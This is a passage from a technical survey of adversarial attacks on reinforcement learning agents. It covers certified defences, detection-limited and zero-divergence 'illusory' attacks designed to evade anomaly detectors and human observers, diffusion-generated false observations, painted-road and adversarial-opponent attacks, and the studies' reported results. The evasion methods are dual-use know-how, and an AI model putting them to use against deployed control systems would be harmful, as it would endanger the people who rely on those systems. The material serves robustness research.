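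### Policy smoothing

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify a victim's return against every attacker with a total ℓ2 budget of B. The victim adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to each reading at every step, and its policy acts on the result. Suppose that the noisy victim wins a game with probability q when there is no attack. Under any attack within the budget, its chance of winning is at least

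Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its centre. A victim that normally wins 95 per cent of its games is certain to win at least 87 per cent if B is half of σ, 74 per cent if B equals σ and 36 per cent if B is twice σ. More noise makes B/σ smaller, but it usually also lowers q, because the victim sees less clearly.

For games with scores, the program applies the formula to the chance of reaching each possible score and combines the results into a lower bound on the average score. Kumar and colleagues estimated these chances from 10,000 episodes per agent, so their certificates hold with 95 per cent confidence.

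The victim's actions reveal something about the noise it has drawn, and an attacker can use this to choose later perturbations. This complicates the proof in a way that does not arise for a classifier. Kumar and colleagues prove that such an attacker can still do no better than the formula allows. The worst case is equivalent to spending the whole budget on one reading at the first step. They also construct a one-step game in which this attack reaches the bound exactly, so improving the formula would require assumptions about the task.

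Under this kind of certificate, a smoothed agent may take several wrong actions as long as its return stays above the certified minimum. By contrast, when Zhang, Chen and colleagues certified the actions of their SA-DQN agents in 2020, a single uncertified action could make it impractical to guarantee the score.

Like the guarantee of Li, Panda and Xiang, this one weakens against an attacker with a per-step limit as episodes grow longer. With B = 1, it covers an attacker that uses an ℓ2 size of 0.075 at every step for only 177 steps, or 1.4 seconds of hopping. Covering all 1,000 steps requires B = 2.37. Keeping B/σ at 1 then requires noise more than twice as large as the normal variation in the hopper's readings, which would make it hard for the hopper to stay upright. The formula also assumes that the attacker can use all of B at the decisive moment, which a per-step limit forbids, so the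 true worst-case return may be much higher than the certificate.

A certificate for the per-step ε-ball covers an attacker with total budget B only if B is no larger than ε, because that attacker could use the whole budget in one step.

The experiments show the same dependence on episode length. In CartPole and in a version of Pong that ends after one point, the certified average return of the smoothed agents was higher than the return undefended agents achieved under attack. In a full game of Pong, which ends when one side has 21 points, the certificate was not useful. The formula allows for a perturbation that affects the whole game, although one perturbation can do little harm beyond the current point.

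The smoothed agents withstood Kumar and colleagues' attacks much better than the certificates guaranteed, but the researchers could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attacks weak. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, give reason to suspect that the attacks were weak. They trained a smoothed agent that removes some of the noise before acting, then attacked it with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 per step. In the game Freeway, an ordinary gradient attack lowered its score only from 34 to 32, while an attack that took the noise into account lowered it to 6.6. In RoadRunner, the score fell from 47,480 to 17,740 under the ordinary attack and to zero under the new one. They also found that earlier smoothed agents scored much lower than ordinary ones without an attack.

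Later work has improved the certificates without removing the trade-off. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) note that the certified return falls rapidly to zero as the budget grows. Their method trains the agent to increase the certifiable budget, rather than only exposing it to noise, and achieves up to twice the certified return of earlier methods. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the approach to budgets on the plain sum of perturbations. It also certifies CartPole agents against a limit on the number of altered actions, since a norm ball does not make sense for discrete actions.

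### Complete control of one sensor

An attacker may also concentrate its effort on a few readings. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a simulated four-wheeled robot that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. When the attacker spread its budget evenly over all the readings, the robot strayed slightly but still arrived. When it put most of the same budget into readings from the front, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal. Concentration helps only if the readings share a budget, as they do under an ℓ2 limit but not under an ℓ∞ limit.

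Real attackers often cannot choose which readings to alter. In 2013, a team from the University of Texas at Austin broadcast false GPS signals to a yacht in the Mediterranean, with the consent of those aboard. The false positions made the yacht appear to drift off course. The crew steered to correct the apparent drift and ended up on a parallel track hundreds of metres from the intended one. The team could control the reported position through these signals, but could not alter the readings of instruments such as the depth sounder.

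A single radius ε cannot accurately describe an attacker who can spoof GPS but cannot alter the compass. In an invented example, an agent steers a ship whose distance from the planned track normally has a standard deviation of 20 metres and whose compass heading has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. If ε is measured in standard deviations, a value of 0.075 lets the attacker misreport the position by only 1.5 metres, far less than a spoofer can achieve, but also lets it misreport the heading by 0.15 degrees. Allowing a false offset of 400 metres requires an ε of 20, which also allows a heading error of 40 degrees. An agent trained against perturbations this large would learn to rely less on its compass, the instrument it most needs when GPS is wrong.

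Giving each reading its own radius solves this problem. The compromised reading gets a large radius, or the whole range of possible values, and every other reading gets zero. The resulting set is still rectangular, and the SA-MDP already allows it. But full control of one sensor affects that reading in the same way that an unlimited state adversary affects all of them. A memoryless victim's worst-case return can then be no better than that of a policy that never had the sensor. If the designer knows which sensor is exposed, training can at best teach such a victim to act without that sensor.

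Often the designer does not know which reading an attacker will alter. Suppose the attacker can take over any one of the hopper's eleven readings but must keep to it for the whole episode. Its choice at the start then restricts every later step, which breaks rectangularity. For a fixed victim, the designer can still find the worst case by solving the problem once for each reading and taking the lowest of the eleven returns. If the attacker can switch to a different reading at every step, a single calculation is enough, because its options do not depend on what it did before.

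## Limits set by detection over time

A common reason for keeping perturbations inside a small ball is that a defender might detect larger ones. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, describe avoiding detection as the purpose of the limit. But the ball limits each step separately, while a defender monitoring the victim can study a whole sequence of readings. The defender may miss a small error in one reading but easily detect it over a hundred, and may never detect a large error if the false readings look normal.

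### How evidence accumulates

Suppose a defender knows how likely each reading is in normal operation and how likely it would be under a certain attack. A reading that is twice as likely under attack has a likelihood ratio of 2, and its logarithm, 0.69, measures how strongly it points to an attack. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of such logarithms:

KL(P ‖ Q) = average of ln [P(x) / Q(x)], with x drawn from P.

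The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if P can produce a reading that Q never does. Swapping P and Q usually changes its value.

Suppose a robot stands still while its height sensor adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an attacker shifts every reading by 0.05. For two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, Samandar, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence*, give the divergence as Δ²/(2σ²). Here that is 0.0025/0.02 = 0.125 nats per step. Divergences add when the noise is independent, so 40 steps yield 5 nats.

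The next table applies this to a defender who averages the readings, knows the direction of the shift and accepts a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm.

| Steps watched | Evidence in nats | Shift divided by the noise in the average | Chance of detecting the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 23% |
| 40 | 5 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 100 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 99.6% |

The percentages apply only to this kind of shift. Samandar and colleagues stress that a KL divergence is an average and does not alone determine the probability of detection, which also depends on how much the likelihood ratio varies.

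If the attacker varies the shift according to a fixed plan, the total evidence is the sum of the squared shifts divided by 2σ². For this sensor, a limit on evidence is therefore a total ℓ2 budget B. A limit of 5 nats gives B = 0.32, which allows 40 shifts of 0.05 or 1,000 shifts of 0.01.

A shift that alternates between +0.05 and −0.05 also yields a divergence of 0.125 nats per step, but it cancels out in the average, so this defender would miss it. The divergence measures the evidence available to a defender who knows the exact pattern of the shift, and real detectors usually extract less.

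### A large change that leaves no trace

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the reverse case. The task lasts one step and starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. The victim sees a report of the state and picks one of two actions. Without an attack, the victim's expected return is 1.

An attacker that always reports the wrong state reduces the return to 0. But A then appears in two thirds of the reports instead of one third, and a defender who watches many episodes will notice. If the attacker instead misreports A every time and B half the time, the victim sees A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. Two thirds of the reports are false and the expected return is only 1/6. But the divergence between normal and attacked reports is zero, so no test of the reports can reveal the attack, however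 long the defender watches.

If A and B are a distance of 1 apart, any ball with ε below 1 excludes every false report. A second sensor or the rewards could expose the false reports, but Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that a deployed victim has no reward signal it can trust.

### A limit on the rate of evidence

*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) studies attackers who alter actions. The victim knows its own command and observes the true next state, but does not see the command that reached the environment. It can therefore check whether the next state is a plausible result of the command it gave.

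They give two reasons why a limit on the size of the change does not make an attack stealthy. Detectability depends on the method the victim uses, and a size limit ignores how the system responds to the altered command. They propose a limit on the information rate:

I = average of KL(P_attacked(· | s, a) ‖ P(· | s, a)) ≤ κ.

P(· | s, a) is the distribution of the next state after command a in state s without an attack, and P_attacked is the distribution after the attacker alters that command. The average is over the states that the victim visits under attack. Russo and Proutiere call the limit ε, but this report uses κ to avoid confusion with the per-step budget.

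The rate determines how quickly a defender can react. Because the start of an attack is unknown, the defender has to keep testing, and false alarms accumulate. Repeating the 40-step test on the height sensor 25 times in a 1,000-step episode would raise a false alarm in about 22 per cent of unattacked episodes. A standard remedy is the CUSUM rule, which keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratios, resets it to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold.

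When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable average delay is approximately

ln(average number of steps between false alarms) / I,

and CUSUM achieves it. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps and I = 0.125, the delay is about 74 steps, or 0.6 seconds of hopping. If the attacker reduces I to a tenth, the delay rises to about 740 steps. A hopper can fall in far less time than that, so even an attack that the defender is certain to detect may succeed first.

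The same altered command can be easy or hard to detect, depending on how noisy the system is. The simulated hopper's physics is deterministic, so a defender with an exact copy of the simulator could recognise any torque change that affects the next state. The information rate would then be infinite, however small ε was. Russo and Proutiere's analysis therefore requires enough randomness that every state an attack can cause could also occur without one. It also assumes that the system settles into a stable long-run pattern, so the information rate describes a sustained attack better than a brief one.

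A test of detection-based limits used a stock-control problem with uncertain demand. One attacker could change each order by up to 3 units, while the other had an information limit of 0.21 nats per step. Both reduced the victim's reward by a similar amount, but the optimal CUSUM detector took about three times as long to detect the attacker with the information limit.

Defenders can use the same mathematics. Russo and Proutiere show how to minimize an upper bound on I among attacks that cause at least a given loss of average reward. A designer can use this to compare policies and choose one under which serious damage is easier to detect. This may help where training cannot produce a robust policy. Their bound on the victim's loss depends on how far an altered action can change the next state, not on the policy, and they take this as a hint that a robust policy may not always exist.

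### A limit on the whole episode

Franzmeyer and colleagues apply their limit to the complete sequence of observations and actions that the victim experiences:

KL(normal sequences ‖ attacked sequences) ≤ K.

Some papers also write ε for the limit on detectable evidence. Here, K limits the total evidence an attacker leaves over an episode, and κ limits the evidence it leaves per step. At a constant 0.005 nats per step, the total reaches 5 nats after 1,000 steps and keeps growing, so any constant positive rate eventually reveals the attacker. Under a limit of K, the longer the episode, the less evidence the attacker can leave per step on average.

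The divergence here also takes the normal distribution first, whereas Russo and Proutiere put the attacked one first. Suppose an attack leaves 90 per cent of episodes unchanged and inserts an impossible reading into the rest. With the normal distribution first, the divergence is ln(1/0.9), or only 0.105 nats. With the attacked distribution first, it is infinite. An attack can therefore satisfy Franzmeyer and colleagues' criterion even if it is unmistakable in one episode out of ten.

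The criterion limits how often any detector can catch the attack. A detector that never raises a false alarm misses the attack with probability at least e⁻ᴷ, which is about 90 per cent when K = 0.1. If the detector may raise false alarms in 3 per cent of normal episodes, its success rate is at most about 17 per cent at K = 0.1, and at K = 0 it can do no better than guess.

### Tests with a detector and with people

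Franzmeyer and colleagues tested attacks on four simulated tasks, with 200 episodes for each of five random seeds. A detector trained on normal episodes gave each step an anomaly score, and a CUSUM rule turned the scores into alarms. They tuned the rule to flag about 3 per cent of unattacked episodes.

The table gives the victim's return and, in brackets, the share of episodes flagged. The standard attack is the learned adversary that Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. This attack and the detection-limited attack each had an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 per step. The zero-divergence attack satisfied K = 0 and had a budget of 1.

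| Task | No attack | Standard attack | Detection-limited attack | Zero-divergence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector flagged the standard attack in 76 to 100 per cent of episodes, even when the perturbation norm was limited to 0.05. How much damage an attack gave up to avoid detection varied widely. On CartPole, the detection-limited attack did almost as much damage as the standard one, while on Hopper the zero-divergence attack removed only 29 per cent of the return.

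The low detection rates apply to one detector, and Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the limit K to its sensitivity in each task. They estimated the divergence with a simple approximation. On HalfCheetah the detector flagged none of the detection-limited episodes but 3.1 per cent of normal ones. The attacked readings therefore looked more regular than normal readings, and a detector that also tested for too few irregularities might flag them.

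Detection seems most useful against large perturbations, where other defences help less. At a budget of 0.05, adding noise to the observations improved victims' performance under attack by an average of 61 per cent, and adversarial training improved it by 10 per cent. At 0.2, the improvements were 15 and 8 per cent. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend combining robust policies with detectors and better-protected sensor hardware. When they counted every flagged episode as harmless, the standard attacks had almost no effect, but this assumes that the victim can respond safely to an alarm, which a hopper in mid-air may not be able to do.

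Ten university students also watched short videos, after first seeing an unattacked example. For each video, they judged whether the system was the same as in the example. The table shows how often they said it was not.

| Videos | Pendulum | CartPole | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| Standard attack | 96.3% | 66.7% | 81.4% |
| Minimum-norm attack | not tested | 83.3% | 83.3% |
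| Detection-limited attack | 37.0% | 27.7% | 32.4% |

The students flagged most videos of norm-limited attacks, but they flagged videos of detection-limited attacks about as often as normal ones. With ten participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference between those last two rates. The CartPole videos were only ten frames long, and the students wrongly flagged a third of the normal videos, so trained operators with more time might do better.

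### What the defender has to know

A detection limit is realistic only if a defender is monitoring the system and knows its normal behaviour. If the height sensor's calibration can drift by 0.05, the defender cannot distinguish the attacker's shift from drift, even after a thousand steps. Normal behaviour can also change for other benign reasons. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when one agent in a team changes its policy, the other agents' observations change as well.

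Rani and Franceschetti (2026) write in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that most detection guarantees assume the defender knows or can estimate the system's dynamics. Their method needs only the values that an agent has learned. In normal operation, these values should roughly satisfy the Bellman equation. The detector averages the discrepancy between the two sides of the equation for each state-action pair and raises an alarm if any average becomes too large.

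The guarantee holds only if the defender has an "information advantage" over the attacker, who feeds the agent false states generated from an imperfect model of the system. The smallest discrepancy these states cause must exceed 2(1 + γ) times the error in the agent's own value estimates. With γ = 0.4 and a value error of 0.1, the threshold is 0.28. If the attacker is active only a quarter of the time, the discrepancy must be four times as large.

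Rani and Franceschetti prove that the learning time a defender needs grows in proportion to the attacker's, and that no detector can improve on this. Their simulations of a random walk with eleven positions agreed with the result. But their formula for the defender's learning time also contains the factor (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 at the γ = 0.4 of their simulations and about 4 million at γ = 0.99. The proof covers only finite tasks and very long observation, so it gives little assurance for a continuous task such as Hopper.

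Practical detectors have narrower blind spots. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) describes one that uses KL divergence to compare the victim's recent pattern of actions with its usual one. It skips the start of each episode, when the estimate is unstable, and its design assumes that the attack continues throughout. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that leading detectors failed on disturbances correlated over time, which would include slow drift. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a comparison of eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly, corrupted observations were fairly easy to detect, but changes in the dynamics took longer to detect.

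### Neither limit contains the other

The set of attacks admissible under a per-step ε-ball and the set admissible under a detection limit overlap, but neither contains the other. A constant shift of 0.05 in the height sensor stays inside a ball of radius 0.05 at every step, but it produces 125 nats of evidence in 1,000 steps, which violates any strict detection limit. The false reports in the two-state task satisfy every detection limit because they produce no evidence, yet they lie outside every ball with ε below 1.

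A limit on how fast perturbations change only removes attackers from the ε-ball, whereas a detection limit can also allow attackers outside it. A policy with a certified return against every ε-admissible attacker may therefore still fail against an undetectable attacker that makes larger changes. A policy that withstands every undetectable attack may also fail against a detectable attack within the ball if nobody is monitoring for attacks or the alarm comes too late.

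The two limits can also apply together, as Russo and Proutiere note and as they do in Franzmeyer and colleagues' detection-limited tests. The exact worst case is harder to compute for such attackers than for the ball or for a total budget, where one extra number in the attacker's state was enough. Franzmeyer and colleagues' attacker must account for everything the victim has observed and done, because whether the next false reading looks normal depends on all the earlier ones.

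## Changes of meaning and changes that can be physically produced

A norm ball limits the numerical size of a perturbation. Size is distinct from whether the perturbation changes what an observation means and whether anyone could physically produce it, although researchers often treat size as a guide to both. A single frame of Pong is enough to show the difference between these three properties.

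### A moved ball and faint noise

Suppose a frame has 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. The ball is a two-by-two square of brightness 0.9 on a background of 0.3 (invented values). Moving the ball elsewhere changes eight pixels by 0.6 each. Faint noise changes all 7,056 pixels by 0.02, some up and some down.

| Change to the frame | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball moved | 0.60 | 1.70 | 4.8 |
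| Faint noise everywhere | 0.02 | 1.68 | 141 |

Moving the ball changes the observation 30 times as much as the noise does in the ℓ∞ norm, about as much in the ℓ2 norm and 1/29 as much in the ℓ1 norm. None of these norms measures how differently the two changes would affect a human player, who would ignore the noise but send the paddle to the wrong place if the ball were shown in a false position.

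Per-step limits also don't measure how easily someone could produce a change. If the victim watches the game through a camera, a sticker on the screen could create a false ball, whereas adding a chosen value to each of 7,056 pixels practically requires access to the data behind the camera. An opponent can also move the ball by hitting it, but then the frame shows the ball's real position.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a similar example from a photograph, where a nearly invisible change had an ℓ2 size of 24.3 but a change that removed a tennis ball had a size of only 23.2. A classifier whose output stays the same under every change up to size 24.3 therefore gives the same output when the tennis ball is removed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found this fault in handwritten-digit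 classifiers defended against norm-limited attacks. Their outputs stayed the same when one digit was changed into another, and a deliberate search for such changes could reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing.

### Images altered by a diffusion model

In November 2025, Sun and colleagues argued that recent defences succeed because norm-limited attacks can barely change what an image means. In an image from the driving simulator AirSim, a norm-limited attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 15/255 added visible noise but left the pedestrians where they were. Sun and colleagues built their own attack with a diffusion model, which generates realistic images by gradually removing noise.

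In the Pong frame, the same limit lets an attacker darken the ball by 0.059 and brighten the background by 0.059, reducing the difference in brightness from 0.6 to 0.48. The ball stays visible, but an object that differs from its background by less than 0.118 could disappear. The choice of norm also matters, since Huang and colleagues' ℓ1 attack drew a false ball in Pong.

Sun and colleagues replace the size limit with a requirement that false images be realistic, meaning within a fixed ℓ2 distance of some state that an agent could reach in the game. The admissible set still consists of norm balls, but with one around every reachable state instead of only the true state. An image changes the meaning if its nearest reachable state is not the true state. Nobody can list all reachable images, so the experiments only approximate these conditions.

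The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O alters part of the current scene, for example by removing the pedestrians from a crossing. SHIFT-I continues the sequence of false observations that the victim has already seen, so a car may appear to have passed the crossing before reaching it. In both versions, the attacker knows the true state and the victim's network and defences.

The table gives average returns over ten runs with an attack at every step. DP-DQN and DMBP defend against attacks by using diffusion models to recover the true image from an altered one. Without an attack, an ordinary DQN agent scored 21 in Pong, 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in AirSim.

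| Agent | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

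No defence protected its agent in Pong. The defended agents did better in Freeway, where SA-DQN, WocaR and DMBP kept more than half of the ordinary agent's normal score under both attacks.

A comparison with older attacks supports the argument about meaning. In Freeway, DP-DQN scored 29.0 under PA-AD at 15/255, 28.5 under the temporally coupled version of PA-AD, and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. An image-cleaning program can restore a ball that is still faintly visible, but it has little to correct in a false image that looks like an ordinary frame.

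However, an attack can do harm without changing the meaning of an image. A gradient attack at only 1/255 made an undefended PPO agent lose every point in Pong. When DMBP cleaned its images, the agent scored 20.8 under the same attack.

Both versions of SHIFT also did damage when they attacked only a quarter of the steps. That fraction understates how much SHIFT-I interferes, because SHIFT-I keeps showing generated images to the victim between attacks. In Freeway, two detectors that measured the change between consecutive frames flagged the norm-limited attacks at 15/255 but neither version of SHIFT. A detector that tracked individual cars might do better.

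Sun and colleagues conclude that existing attacks achieve at most two of three properties: changing the meaning of the current image, agreeing with what the victim has recently observed, and staying faithful to the true trajectory. They define the observed images as faithful if their ℓ2 distances from the true images over the last few steps add up to no more than a set limit. This sum is hard to calculate directly, so the experiments use two measures of visual similarity instead.

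| Attack | Changes the meaning | Agrees with the observed history | Faithful to the true trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small norm-limited perturbation | no | yes | yes |
| SHIFT-O | yes | not fully | yes |
| SHIFT-I | yes | yes | no |

When SHIFT-O removes a pedestrian, the victim may detect the sudden change between two frames. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps, but its images drift so far from the true state that a single true image would reveal the attack.

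Sun and colleagues call this a "fundamental trilemma", but they base it on current attacks and do not prove that the three properties cannot all hold at once. In Pong, for example, a false report could show the ball leaving the opponent's paddle at a slightly different angle. This would change what the victim should do and differ from the truth in about eight pixels. It would also agree with the earlier frames if the image were too coarse to show exactly where the ball hit the paddle.

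Researchers have continued to use the ball since the study, including two of the people who wrote it. Those two worked with Venkatesh on the 2026 tests of pessimistic Q-learning, which explicitly exclude changes of meaning outside the ball.

### Brightness, blur and tilted images

Ordinary changes can also move an image outside the ε-ball without changing the image's meaning. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tests changes in brightness and contrast, blur, compression, rotation, shifts and changes of perspective. The attacker picks one transformation and applies it to every frame, without seeing the victim's network or the current state. The admissible set contains transformations that stay within a limit on perceptual distance, an estimate of how different two images look to people.

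Shifting the image in the Atari game BankHeist by one pixel in each direction cut an ordinary agent's score by 98.5 per cent, and rotating it by 1.4 degrees cut the score by 99.7 per cent. A gradient attack designed for that agent cut it by 98.2 per cent. A one-pixel shift has a large ℓ∞ size because it changes pixels at the edge of a bright object by the object's full contrast, so training at ε = 1/255 does not include such shifts.

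Korkmaz's more controversial finding is that ordinary agents withstood such changes better than agents trained against norm-limited attacks. The strongest evidence comes from varying the size of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness ruined the adversarially trained agent's score but hardly affected the ordinary agent's. If brightness is measured on the standard 0 to 255 scale, even the smallest of these changes is about three times the usual ε of 1/255.

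The comparison at fixed settings was less clear. Most changes severely reduced every agent's score, but blur in BankHeist removed 98.3 per cent of the ordinary agent's score and only 0.3 per cent of the SA agent's. The settings came from the experiments on ordinary agents, which may have put the ordinary agents at a disadvantage.

Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, had already found that the smallest harmful perturbations for adversarially trained agents contained more low frequencies, meaning changes that vary slowly across the image, which is a possible explanation. A brightness change is an extreme case because it affects the whole image together. Blur mostly removes fine detail, so an agent that relies less on fine detail might withstand it better, as the SA agent did in BankHeist.

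*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeated the conclusion that certified adversarial training increases vulnerability to natural changes. A later test by Sun and colleagues does not support this conclusion as a general rule. The table gives their reported scores.

| Change | Pong, DQN | Pong, SA-DQN | Pong, DMBP | Freeway, DQN | Freeway, SA-DQN | Freeway, DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
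| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

SA-DQN did better than the ordinary agent in five of the eight comparisons, tied one and did worse in two. How much three of its five wins matter depends on the game. In Pong, for example, a score of −20 instead of −21 is still a heavy defeat. Sun and colleagues compared the two agents at only one strength of each change, so ordinary agents might do better at other strengths.

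DMBP did best throughout. These transformations preserve the relative positions of the ball and paddles, so the diffusion model still has the information it needs.

### Painted roads and heavier robots

An attacker who cannot modify the victim's data may still be able to place something in front of its camera. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) studied black lines painted on a simulated road, meant to make a car enter the wrong lane or leave the road. The admissible set contains patterns of lines on the road surface, and the car's position determines how they appear at each step.

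In *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) placed a 25-by-30-pixel rectangle beside a simulated racetrack. The attacker chooses one greyscale pattern for the rectangle, which stays at the same place on the ground throughout the attack. The paper limits the pattern's values to an absolute value of at most 0.9. Because the pattern replaces whatever it covers, this limit restricts how bright the pattern is rather than how much the scene changes, unlike the per-step budget in Definition 3.1.

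The attacker tried to steer the car to a chosen place within 25 steps. It succeeded on a straight road and on left and right bends, although the car did not finish facing exactly the intended direction. The victim's reward fell by 18 to 32 per cent. Random patterns did not change the reward in two of the scenarios and reduced it by 11 per cent in the third.

The attacker chooses one pattern that determines its contribution to all 25 images, so it cannot choose each step's perturbation independently, and the admissible set is not rectangular. The attacker also has to plan for the car's movement. Moving the rectangle partly out of view weakened the attack. Extending the attack to 30 steps also weakened it, because the car left the rectangle behind. Buddareddygari and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the policy and tested only one simple simulator with a view from above, so the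 results are weak evidence about real roads.

Other physical attacks change the robot or its surroundings. In *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (2017), Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues let parameters such as mass and friction range from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values. They distinguished these changes from noise in the observations and from "process noise", which moves the robot itself. For process noise, they required the altered state to remain within the state space.

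A sequence of parameter values may be implausible even if each value is plausible. In their training, the program could choose new parameters at any step, with a probability that rose to 0.5, so a hopper's mass could triple within 0.008 seconds. Zouitine and colleagues later limited the rate of change, which excludes such jumps.

Mandlekar and colleagues found that agents trained with changing parameters coped much better with altered masses and friction than ordinary agents. Random changes worked nearly as well as adversarial ones, and the researchers considered it unclear whether the adversary added a substantial benefit. Training results varied so much that they compared only the best of 15 agents of each type.

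### An opponent that wins without standing up

An attacker that shares an environment with the victim can mislead it through behavior alone. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) gave the attacker control of the opponent in games between simulated robots. The admissible set contains every action the opponent's motors can perform, however unusual the resulting movements. The attacker cannot directly alter the victim's observations or commands.

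In one game, the victim has to run past a blocker to a finish line. Gleave and colleagues trained a blocker that stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the victim often fell without being touched. The blocker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many as the victim.

They also tested a "masked" victim, which always received the same typical starting position for the opponent instead of the opponent's actual position. The table gives the opponent's share of wins.

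| Opponent | Victim that sees the opponent | Masked victim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

When the victim could not see its opponent, it played worse against normal opponents but almost never lost to the attacker. The attacker therefore won through what the victim saw rather than by physically blocking it. Unfamiliar behaviour alone did not explain these wins, because opponents that moved randomly or lay still won less than 1 per cent of the time.

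Under Definition 3.1, this attack has zero perturbation at every step, because the victim sees the true state and its commands reach its motors unchanged. However, a certificate for the ε-ball does not cover the attack, because it relies on fixed transition probabilities. In a game, those probabilities depend on the opponent's behaviour, so replacing the opponent changes them.

The attack worked less well in a sumo game between four-legged robots than in the same game between humanoids. The attacker controlled 15 of the numbers that the four-legged victim observed, compared with 24 for the humanoid. Gleave and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the attacker controlling fewer of these numbers, although four legs may also make a robot harder to topple.

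Training the victims further against the original attacker reduced its wins in the running game from 87 to about 10 per cent. But new attackers trained against the retrained victims won at least as often as the original attacker first had, by tripping them. The retraining also made victims worse against a normal opponent, even when it included both the attacker and a normal opponent.

The weakness also affects systems other than simulated robots. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) describes attackers that beat superhuman Go programs more than 77 per cent of the time but lose to ordinary amateurs. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neutral agents that share an environment with the victim, and tests it in a driving simulator.

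### The ball as a minimum test

The norm ball can be defended without claiming that it describes real attackers. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness within it does not imply robustness against more realistic attacks. But they argue that an agent without this robustness will "almost certainly" be vulnerable to those attacks too, and that a precisely defined problem helps researchers build strong defences. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) also defends studying norm-limited attackers.

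*Position* (2025) calls robustness to norm-limited perturbations a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved, and argues that research on language models has moved to problems that are harder to define and evaluate. Replacing the norm ball with "all realistic images" also makes the problem harder to define and evaluate, as Sun and colleagues' approximations illustrate.

What a result shows about another attacker depends on how the two admissible sets overlap.

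- **Failing the test** proves that an agent is vulnerable to any attacker who can do everything the ball allows. Someone who can overwrite the victim's input is an example.
- **Passing it** proves that an agent is safe from any attacker whose options all lie within the ball, such as a sensor offset smaller than ε. A pass here means a certified return, not just a failed attack.

Neither result proves anything about the painted road or the fallen blocker, because the set of possible perturbations in each case neither contains the ε-ball nor lies within it. In these cases, "almost certainly" is a judgement based on experience, and it has exceptions. For example, an agent may fail when its observations are perturbed directly at ε = 0.001 but be safe from the same perturbations made in front of its camera, because 8-bit rounding erases them.

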